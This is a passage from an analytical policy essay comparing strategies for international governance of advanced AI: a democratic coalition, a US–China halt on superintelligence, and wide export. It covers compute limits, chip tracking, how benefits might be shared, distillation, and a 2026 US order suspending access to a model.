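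They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the chance of China building ASI to below 10 percent.

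Whether inspections could do this depends partly on whether they can prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and both will be widespread. They are more hopeful about controlling ASI, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy yet depends on it. This seems too optimistic. The companies most likely to build ASI also sell general-purpose models, and they could train both on the same chips in the same buildings. An agreement would have to specify which parts of their ordinary business were allowed.

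### A halt led by both rivals

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draw that line by the amount of computation used in training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned about uncontrolled AI. Their draft would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the ban would stop new training at a scale companies had already passed. People could keep using existing models.

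To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored facilities, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find hidden facilities.

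The draft would also ban research that leads towards ASI, though its designers admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, so a limit on computation alone would soon stop working. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use an unmonitored run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations to match what 10<sup>24</sup> achieves today.

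Amodei's entente starts with states that share democratic values and targets the main rival, whereas the agreement Scher and colleagues propose starts with that rival, because a halt would fail without it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might reach the same point in a couple of years. The United States and China would therefore bring in as many countries as possible and govern the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states.

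The instruments would be familiar, but the targets would change. States that joined could get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face chip controls, sanctions and visa bans, and members could disrupt a project that kept going. A democracy that insisted on building frontier AI would face these penalties, and China, if it complied, would help impose them. Courted states would get a smaller carrot, since the halt gives up many of the benefits of more capable AI. They would also lose the bargaining power they have when two rivals compete for their support.

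The designers acknowledge that their plan gives up America's lead, might expose secrets to inspectors and leaves some room for authoritarian abuse. They think the risk of abuse is greater on the present course, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling an ASI. They also cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and argue that governments tolerate only risks far below 10 percent in other fields, such as nuclear power.

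### Could anyone agree to slow down?

Amodei's main reply is that a halt will not happen. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company declines to build it, others will do so nearly as fast. Even if every company in every democracy stopped, autocracies would continue, because the potential gains are enormous and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a promise to stop. He adds that even modest rules are hard to pass in Washington because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year.

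He does see a way to slow down slightly, by denying chips to autocracies for safety as well as military reasons. He thinks this could delay them by a few years at most, before they make their own chips. The democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully, while shared laws restrained the race between their own companies.

The laboratories' quick endorsement of a slower pace in September 2026 suggests that companies may be more willing to agree than he feared, at least in words. His pessimism about governments is better supported. Scher and colleagues accept that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to stop, and they offer a staged version of their plan, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. They expect the political will to appear once leaders understand the danger. That could happen, but leaders might also conclude from the same evidence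 that coming second is too dangerous.

Amodei's claim about enforcement is weaker. His plan assumes that chips are scarce and traceable enough for a coalition to keep them from China, and if they are, inspectors could probably count them too, at least until China has a large supply of its own. A reader commented on his essay that Amodei criticises people who are certain that AI will escape control, yet is nearly as certain that diplomacy will fail, when both are hard to predict.

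The inspectors would have to start soon. Scher and colleagues designed their controls for the training of AI models, but they warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to police how people run existing models. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work on the next generation of models.

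### Who writes the rules

A halt governed by Washington and Beijing would leave most states with little say. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, makes the same complaint about Amodei's coalition. He welcomes Amodei's support for binding regulation, but thinks the international part of the plan ignores where the dangers lie. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined the coalition. Inspectors therefore need access to the places where such risks arise, including unfriendly states, and a coalition of friendly states can't give them that access.

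His other objection concerns legitimacy. Governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write, yet Amodei mentions developing countries only once in his June 2026 proposal, as possible recipients of benefits. Many of these countries are badly exposed to AI's dangers because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their cyberdefences are weak and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan wants them to have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. He proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification, and a body whose authority extends beyond any single bloc to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He points to the nuclear treaty and its inspectors as institutions designed for rivals as well as friends.

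The criticism about recipients is largely fair. Amodei would let other countries in later, under standards the founding democracies had already written. O'Keefe's plan lets recipients help write the terms, which shows that a coalition could do better without including every country. Ryan's criticism also applies to some of the coalition's opponents. Tegmark would have two great powers strong-arm everyone else, and Scher and colleagues would put the same two in charge.

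Ryan's remedy has a timing problem. Talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, when the United States rejected the draft text. Ryan cites this example and concludes that governments should begin early. But Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive within a year or two, and a ten-year negotiation would then finish long after the decisive period. A small group that already agrees could at least start immediately.

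### The case for selling widely

Advocates of wide export reject the premise behind the other camps' urgency. Winter-Levy's *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024) describes three strategies in the American debate, drawing on dozens of interviews, including some in Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. Control keeps the best AI within a small club of allies, diffusion exports it as fast as possible, and leverage, which falls between them, trades exports for concessions. Amodei's entente mostly applies control to chips and leverage to AI's benefits.

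The argument for diffusion starts from history. Technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken decades to spread through economies and armies. The country that used them most widely gained more than the one that invented them. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery to itself during the Industrial Revolution, and in this account the attempt mainly shrank the market for British firms. If AI follows the same pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier matters much less than having the world's businesses and governments run on American systems.

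Refusing to sell may also create competitors. Some analysts think US controls on commercial satellites helped rival space industries grow. Saudi Arabia, which had faced limits on buying advanced American chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI firm Zhipu. Customers who adopt one supplier's cloud services and software find it costly to switch, so a supplier that sells early can keep its customers. Running a trained model may also need fewer top chips than training one, so China could compete for that business sooner.

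Some supporters also claim a political benefit. Jacob Helberg, who later presented Pax Silica, argued that most countries would have to choose between American AI that embodies privacy and free speech and Chinese AI built for surveillance and censorship. On this view, exports promote democracy without a bargain. This is probably the weakest part of the case, because a government that wants to watch its critics could use an American model to sort through their messages, whatever values its designers hold.

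Winter-Levy notes that some support for diffusion is self-serving, since chipmakers and cloud companies stand to lose billions from controls. But advocates of diffusion also identify real problems with bargaining. Microsoft complained that it had to wait a long time for licences to ship components for its partnership with the Emirati company G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, China cited the delay as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable. An entente that negotiated over every benefit would often face such delays.

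### The American export programme

The Trump administration has put much of this strategy into practice. It announced an AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the resulting American AI Exports Program began taking proposals from companies in April 2026 (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*). When the Department of Commerce (2026) announced the call for proposals, it described exports to allies as essential to continued American leadership in AI.

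Under the programme, companies form a consortium and offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company to lead each consortium and excludes members from "countries of concern", a legal category that covers adversaries such as China. The government presumes that a package has enough domestic content if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. In exceptional cases, a foreign firm may supply the main hardware or the models in packages for its own country. Approved consortia may get diplomatic help, faster review of export licences and referrals for federal finance.

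The call sets no political conditions for buyers and requires little of them beyond the purchase. They need not promote democracy, restrain their police or support American positions at the UN. The programme still uses AI to compete with China, since proposals look stronger if American help could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern.

Companies submitted 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). By November the programme had become American SI Exports (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and Commerce had picked 33 consortia, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme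 as economic statecraft, not simply approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

Their objection matters a great deal for an entente, because a government that can already buy American chips and models has less reason to offer political support in exchange for them. By selling widely, the United States would make staying out more attractive to the states it hoped to recruit. An advocate of wide export could answer that the United States would gain leverage later, once customers depend on American updates and spare parts. But using that leverage would confirm the fear of dependence that sends some customers to China.

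A rule announced in November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In January, by contrast, the United States was preparing to loosen controls on China by letting Nvidia sell its H200 processors there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that Amodei called the plan "crazy".

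Amodei objects that selling chips gives the buyer far more than an ordinary export, such as a car, would. If a large data centre can soon hold a country of geniuses, the buyer gets something closer to an army, and the seller's market share is a poor measure of who has won. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compares chip sales to China with selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also rejects the hope that China will become dependent on American chips. He argues that China is determined to build its own industry whatever happens, so sales would only strengthen it during the few years that matter most.

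That reasoning is stronger for China than for the states the entente is courting. Amodei accepts that data centres in less democratic countries might help democracies compete, particularly if companies from democracies control them, but he urges caution about very large ones because a host government could seize them. A modest data centre for Kenyan hospitals would give Kenya little military power, so he and the export camp could agree on many such sales. They would still disagree about whether to ask for anything in return.

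### The facts in dispute

The camps disagree first about how fast AI will change economies and armies. If it takes decades, a short lead is worth little and the export camp is largely right. The other two camps expect a decisive change within years, and the evidence on AI's abilities favours them. Amodei noted in June 2026 that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but were now doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. It is much less certain how fast hospitals, factories and armies will start using those abilities.

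Those who expect rapid change disagree about how long it would take to learn to control powerful AI. Amodei thinks a buffer of a few years, if democracies use it well, would probably be enough to build it safely. Tegmark and Scher and colleagues think the problem could take decades. They also disagree about whether AI-enabled autocracy would be permanent. If repressive governments would eventually fall anyway, an agreement that leaves them in place for a while would do far less harm than Amodei fears.

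A halt also requires China to stop if the United States does, and to let others verify that it has. Amodei doubts that anything could persuade China to do this. Katzke and Futerman think self-preservation would persuade it, once both governments understood the danger. Whether China would agree depends partly on inspection technology, but more on what its leaders believe about AI and American intentions.

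The last dispute is about what denial achieves. Amodei expects it to gain a few years, while the export camp expects it to enrich foreign competitors and speed up China's chip industry. If the export camp is right, joint control would also be harder to enforce, because the halt Scher and colleagues propose depends on chips being scarce and traceable.

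## Can the benefits be shared without sharing the power?

In an entente, a coalition offers other countries the benefits of advanced AI (the carrot) while keeping the power that comes with it (the stick). This works only if the benefits can be shared without the power. An AI-designed malaria vaccine is easy to share this way, because a clinic can use it without learning anything about the system that designed it. A general-purpose model is harder to share this way, because clinics and armies can use the same planning skill.

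In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would bring advanced systems to underserved societies. They compared it to Gavi, which helps poorer countries get vaccines. They saw two main obstacles. The technology has military as well as civilian uses, and many of the intended recipients lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from it.

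*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides the possible benefits into money, access to AI systems, and the resources for building and running them. How much power the coalition gives away depends heavily on which of these it shares.

### Money and medicines

Cash is the most flexible benefit, since a recipient government can spend it on power lines or schools if it needs those more than AI. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any future profits above a very high threshold. Governments could also tax AI profits and add the money to their aid budgets. The coalition can stop future payments but can't recover what the recipient has already spent.

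Countries that receive a share of the wealth could spend some of it on weapons. If Amodei's dream scenario came true and incomes in sub-Saharan Africa rose about sixfold in ten years, an army that kept the same share of national income would have about six times as much to spend. The coalition could probably accept that, because its own economies would be growing too and it would still hold the security-critical AI. A more likely problem is that the money never arrives. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

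Sharing medicines and other finished products gives away even less power. Dennis and colleagues treat narrow AI applications similarly, because a tool built for health services or farming raises fewer security concerns than a general model.

### Access to a model

With supervised access, the developer runs the model on its own machines and customers send it requests over the internet. A recipient avoids the cost of building a model and can create its own services on top of one, such as a tutor that follows the national curriculum. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, limit how customers modify the model, and cut anyone off. In June 2026, foreign customers abruptly but temporarily lost access to Claude Fable 5.

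Models are already on sale in most countries, but many people can't afford them. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or at least 20 percent of average income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues also priced a month of moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) each of input and output. It cost about $18, or 9 percent of monthly GDP per head in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia.

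The price of a given level of ability keeps falling, but the best models are still expensive. At the prices listed in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable public model, the same use costs $48. Using the same income figures, that would be about 24 percent of income in India and 45 percent in Ethiopia. Subsidies could therefore make a real difference even where companies already sell access. Developers could also charge less in poorer countries, as streaming services do, though customers in richer countries might disguise their location to get the lower price.

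### Chips and weights

Computing power has more uses than access to a single model, because a recipient can use it to train small models, adapt existing ones and run public services. If the machines stay in the provider's data centres abroad, the provider can reduce or end access at any time. If the chips are in the recipient's own country, the coalition can refuse to supply replacements and software updates, but the installed chips keep working until they wear out or become obsolete. Local chips also let a hospital system keep patient records in the country.

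Model weights offer the most independence. A state that has them can run the model without connecting to a foreign service, keep it after a quarrel with the supplier, and adapt it to local languages, which matters because most leading models work best in English. India has made applications built on open models a core part of its national AI programme. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, warns that users can modify these models to get around their safeguards. Sharing know-how transfers even more capability, because engineers who understand how to train a model can build the next one. Civilian nuclear aid helped some weapons programmes in a similar way.

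Nobody seems to have measured how much military capability each kind of benefit adds, so any ranking is partly guesswork.

| Form of benefit | What the recipient gains | Can the coalition take it back? | What it adds to military or cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Freedom to buy what it needs most | It can only stop future payments | Little directly, though money also buys arms |
| Medicines and other finished products | Better health or higher incomes, without needing AI expertise | It can only stop future deliveries | Very little |
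| Supervised access to a model | Most of the model's civilian uses, without the cost of building it | Yes, at once | Moderate; filters can block help with hacking, but general coding and planning remain |
| Computing power in a foreign data centre | Capacity to adapt and run its own models | Yes, at once | Moderate to high, depending on the amount and the supervision |
| Chips on its own soil | The same capacity, with more control over data and operations | Only future supplies and support | Low for a small data centre, high for a very large one |
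| Model weights with know-how | Independence and a base for its own AI industry | No | High for a frontier model, since the recipient can also remove the safeguards |

### Electricity, connections and skills

The AI-based benefits do little for a clinic without electricity. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent of people were online in 2023. A study of the region found that 47 percent of city residents had access, compared with 12 percent of rural residents. Women there were also 37 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet. Many people's phones are too weak to run useful AI applications well.

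Recipients need skilled people too, and often lose them. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Recipients also lack local data, a gap the Canadian company Cohere tried to narrow with Aya, a public dataset covering dozens of underrepresented languages. A shortage of one input makes the others less useful. Advanced chips achieve little without engineers who can use them, and those engineers have good reason to emigrate if they have no chips to work on.

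Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend that rich countries start at once with digital infrastructure and narrow applications for development. This seems right for the recipients, and these benefits are also among the easiest to separate from military power. They are less useful to an entente as a bargaining tool, because a fibre-optic cable helps a country whether or not it supports the coalition, and China can also lay one.

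### What a recipient can keep

O'Keefe wants benefits to be "empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", so that no state can leave the agreement with chips and model weights. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines technology transfer and capacity-building with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

Keeping control of a model conflicts with keeping its recipients independent. Suppose a government uses supervised access to run its tax collection and hospital appointments, and over several years retrains its staff and closes the old offices. Withdrawing the model would then do far more damage than never offering it would have done. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country in this position could face demands to change its policies. The coalition could avoid this dependence by handing over the weights, but it couldn't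 get them back if the government sided with a rival.

Suppose a benefit is worth 10 a year to the recipient, which could keep a share *k* of it after leaving. By leaving, the recipient would lose 10(1 − *k*), which is the coalition's leverage. It would keep 10*k*, which is its protection if the coalition breaks its promise. These add up to 10, so any increase in the recipient's protection reduces the coalition's leverage by the same amount. The share *k* is close to 0 for supervised access and starts close to 1 for model weights.

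The conflict matters much less for security when the benefit is harmless. A vaccine factory passes O'Keefe's test even though the coalition can't take it back, because a state that left the coalition and kept the factory would gain no dangerous AI. But the factory wouldn't secure that state's continuing support. If the coalition wants votes or help with export controls year after year, it has to keep providing something the state would miss.

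Sharing technology that becomes outdated may be the best compromise. A recipient could own chips and the weights of an older model, but depend on the coalition for the next generation of both. If it left, public services such as its tax office would keep working while its technology gradually fell behind. This would give it time to find another supplier, and the coalition would still have some leverage. But an older model that can help someone design a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one appears, unless defences have improved.

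Sharing can also draw a lagging state into the race. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which a transfer of technology narrows the gap between the leader and a lagging state, which may then enter a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. That is a strong reason to be more careful about giving weights or large amounts of computing power to a serious competitor than to a country with no frontier programme.

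### One model on different terms

Anthropic already tries to separate benefits from dangerous capabilities within a single model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for the capabilities those safeguards restrict. The arrangement dates from June, when the company reserved the less restricted version for a small group of partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

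In most Claude applications, the safeguards send a flagged question to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Claude Opus 5. Security teams and life science researchers can apply for fuller access through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. For large organisations, it plans instead to run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. That might matter a great deal to a foreign health ministry, which may not want an American company to hold its patients' records.

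The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly in much scientific work. On one test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Biology is harder because the knowledge that helps researchers develop a drug can also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 85.1 percent on designing proteins that bind to a target, a useful skill in drug development, but gives no Fable score for that test. The benefits Amodei would offer are largely medical, so the coalition would have to restrict AI in one of the fields where recipients want it most. A verification programme could help if it gave a laboratory in Nairobi the same chance of approval as one in Boston.

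A coalition could copy this arrangement and set terms by country as well as by organisation, but it would still have to decide which abilities to filter. Anthropic describes safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but no similar filter for most engineering or planning. Its public model can design hardware components, coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents and control robots in simulation. Those skills would help a drone manufacturer as well as a farm machinery company. Amodei's list of military uses for a country of geniuses includes strategy and drone manufacture, which are much harder to distinguish from civilian work than hacking is.

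Filters also fail sometimes, and even the American models in the US government's jailbreak tests complied with some malicious requests. Supervised access at least lets a developer fix a filter after discovering a weakness, which it can't do if somebody else holds the weights.

Restrictions of this kind may not last long either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, and let only a handful of organisations use the model. The company released a public version with safeguards less than three months later. Courted states could therefore get most of a frontier model's benefits soon after the first users, but the coalition might have exclusive use of the model's general abilities, as opposed to its hacking skills, for only a few months.

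### Copying through answers

Supervised access keeps the weights private, but others can still reproduce some of the model's abilities by using its answers. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's skill at a much lower cost. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can use it to copy someone else's.

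A joint advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this since at least late 2024. It says distillation greatly shortened their development times and reduced their costs. It also says Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 and the advisory appeared in September, so if the agencies are right, the copying took less than four months.

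This weakens the case for supervised access as a way to share benefits without power. Even if the coalition withdraws a customer's access, it can't withdraw what another model has already learned. If the copier publishes its own weights, every courted state can use some of the copied ability without asking the coalition. The copy is incomplete, though, because nobody can train on any answer about hacking that Fable's safeguards withhold. General programming skill is easier to copy, and some of it carries over to finding software flaws.

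Developers can reduce the leakage. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres could push the release into 2027. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 in November, and says it matches models three or four times its size. Slowing distillation seems to hurt Chinese developers, but they have other ways to improve their models.

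The defences could also make courted states trust the coalition less. The American agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the copied data less valuable. A university or ministry that uses a model heavily might be suspected by mistake and get worse answers without knowing why. Other governments that heard about the case would then have reason to doubt the answers they get.

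### What controls on chips could add

A coalition that puts computing power in a recipient country could try to build some supervision into the hardware. Location controls check where a chip is, while use controls limit what it can do. American legislation has focused on location. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering as part of its annual defence bill in late 2026, would require a way to detect the diversion of exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains that the version a House committee passed in March lists several methods, including periodic inspections and signals that help verify a chip's location, and would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require one of them. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, sensibly objects that inspectors must give little or no notice, or the owner could move smuggled chips before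 they arrive.

The basic technology seems feasible. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips using signal delays, the method Belfield describes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it. A demonstration doesn't prove that the checks would withstand a government determined to defeat them.

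Knowing a chip's location would help prevent smuggling, but it wouldn't reveal who was using the chip or why. A Chinese company could rent it over the internet without moving it. If a host government seized a data centre and gave it to the army, every chip would still be in the approved place. An amendment from Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman from Michigan, addresses part of this gap. It would have the government look for ways to verify whether anyone had illegally accessed a chip, as well as whether anyone had diverted it.

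Controls on use would go further, but they are less developed. Cloud companies could classify the jobs on their machines to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. The hardware might have to enforce the limits on chips the recipient owns. O'Keefe calls such mechanisms speculative and says nobody knows how robust they can become against a well-resourced opponent. Dennis and colleagues also think these mechanisms need much more research.

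The Chip Security Act deliberately stops short of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by saying that it forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The wording it quotes is weaker than a ban, since it only rules out reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could open security holes in systems that America's allies depend on.

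A kill switch would also bring back the dependence that a government hoped to escape by owning its chips. Belfield's proposed limit on how fast chips exchange data might avoid this, because the manufacturer could fix the limit in advance and nobody would need to control it afterwards. A state that left the coalition could keep running its hospital software, but couldn't combine its chips into a cluster for training a frontier model. That comes closer to O'Keefe's condition than a remote switch does. The limit wouldn't stop the state from running many copies of a powerful model that somebody else had trained, so the coalition would still have to prevent it from getting the weights.

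## Would the coalition keep its promise?

The safest ways of sharing AI let the coalition stop sharing it later. A government that trades its support for benefits therefore has to judge whether the benefits will continue once the coalition has what it wanted. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would like fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now.

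Amodei's timetable makes the problem worse. The coalition needs other states' help while it is building its lead, but he expects the health gains to reach the poorest countries over the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Courted states would help first and then seek the promised benefits from a coalition that might by then have overwhelming military superiority.

### When sharing pays

A small repeated game makes the problem more precise. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers.

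At the start of each year, the courted states give the coalition support worth *v*. The coalition then either shares its benefits, losing *c*, or withholds them. It values a gain next year at a fraction *δ* of the same gain today. If it ever withholds them, the courted states stop supporting it for good.

If the coalition always shares, it gains *v* − *c* every year, which is worth (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) today. If it withholds, it gets this year's *v* without giving up *c*, but gets nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good as withholding only when (*v* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *v*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *v* − *c* ≥ *v* − *δv*, which simplifies to *c* ≤ *δv*. What the coalition gives up by sharing this year must be no more than next year's support is worth today.

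Suppose *c* is 3 and *δ* is 0.8. If support is worth 10, *δv* is 8 and the coalition shares, because keeping the promise is worth 35 in total and breaking it only 10. If support is worth 3, *δv* is 2.4 and the coalition withholds, because sharing would bring no net gain and withholding brings a single gain of 3.

Military superiority could plausibly take the coalition from 10 to 3. While the coalition fears losing to China, it wants as many governments as possible to enforce chip controls and keep Chinese systems out, but it needs their help much less once it is far ahead.

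Courted states can work this out too. Suppose everyone knows that *v* will drop to 3 in 2030 and stay there. The courted states expect no benefits in 2030, so they give no support that year. The coalition therefore has no future support to protect in 2029, so it withholds benefits that year. The courted states expect this and give no support in 2029 either. The same reasoning applies to 2028 and every year before it, so the bargain never starts.

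In reality nobody knows when superiority will arrive, which makes the promise slightly more credible. If it has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the coalition has to halve the value of next year's support as well as discount it. With *v* at 10, that leaves 4, which is still more than the cost of 3, so the coalition keeps sharing for now. But the courted states can then expect only two years of benefits on average, so they have little reason to give up much in return.

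The coalition may be more willing to share after it gains superiority than the game implies. Powerful AI should make medicines and teaching cheaper to provide, and if *c* fell to 2, the coalition would keep sharing even with *v* at 3. Its leaders might also care about the recipients. If a government agreed with Amodei that leaving poor countries behind would be a moral failure, it would count their gains as partly its own. Still, most rich countries miss the UN's aid target, so a courted state would be unwise to rely on generosity alone.

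The game also assumes, too optimistically, that courted states can withdraw all their support. If they depend on the coalition so heavily that they would withdraw only a share *s* of it, the condition tightens to *c* ≤ *δsv*. With *v* at 10, the coalition can profit from breaking its promise whenever *s* is below 37.5 percent. A state that has rebuilt its tax office and hospitals around the coalition's models could easily be that dependent.

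### What could bind the coalition

A promise is more believable if breaking it brings a penalty beyond the loss of goodwill. The extra penalty need not be large. With *v* at 3, a further loss of 0.75 in every later year would be just enough to keep the coalition sharing.

A treaty is the obvious instrument. It would list what members must provide, on what grounds they may suspend it, and how much notice they must give. It would make a breach visible and give its opponents in the leading country something to cite, although no court can force a superpower to comply. The nuclear powers, for example, accepted a duty to pursue disarmament and still have their weapons. Opponents of a breach would have a stronger case if the legislature had also written the coalition treaty's obligations into national law, because a president can reverse an executive policy overnight.

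O'Keefe would give recipients a part in writing the terms, and they could also have a say in any decision to suspend benefits. But a vote on a council would mean little as long as one government could order a company to switch off a model. Shared governance would have to extend to the servers, for example by placing them in several countries under operators who answer to a joint board. The United States might accept that for a medical model but would almost certainly refuse it for security-critical AI.

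Recipients would also be safer if they held assets that the coalition can't take back, but the coalition would limit how many chips and model weights it handed over because it would lose leverage. It could more easily give money and medicine. Before asking recipients for sacrifices, it could pay several years of support into a fund they control or build vaccine factories in their countries. They would then lose less if the coalition later stopped its support.

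Some allies could retaliate. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* names Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea among the partners crucial to the chip and AI supply chain, and argues that no credible export control regime for frontier AI can work without them. If the United States withheld models, these countries could withhold lithography machines or memory chips. The threat is serious, but it would take effect slowly. An American order can cut off access to a model within hours, whereas a Dutch refusal to ship machines would mainly affect future chip production. The threat would also weaken if AI helped American companies develop substitutes. Most courted states, including Kenya, have no such goods to withhold.

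### The tiers of January 2025

The United States has already published one set of terms for sharing AI chips and abandoned it within months. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Most other countries, including India and Poland, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The framework largely barred sales to the bottom tier, which included China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes.

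In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. Many middle-tier countries welcomed the change, but for an entente its speed matters more than its direction. A government that had planned its data centres around its place in the tiers would have had to start again after four months because the US had elected a different president.

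### The order of 12 June 2026

The strongest evidence comes from an American order that cut off foreigners, including allies, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable, but the less restricted Mythos went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations to find and fix flaws in important software.

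Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working. Anthropic announced the shutdown on 12 June, though some accounts date it a day later.

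The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

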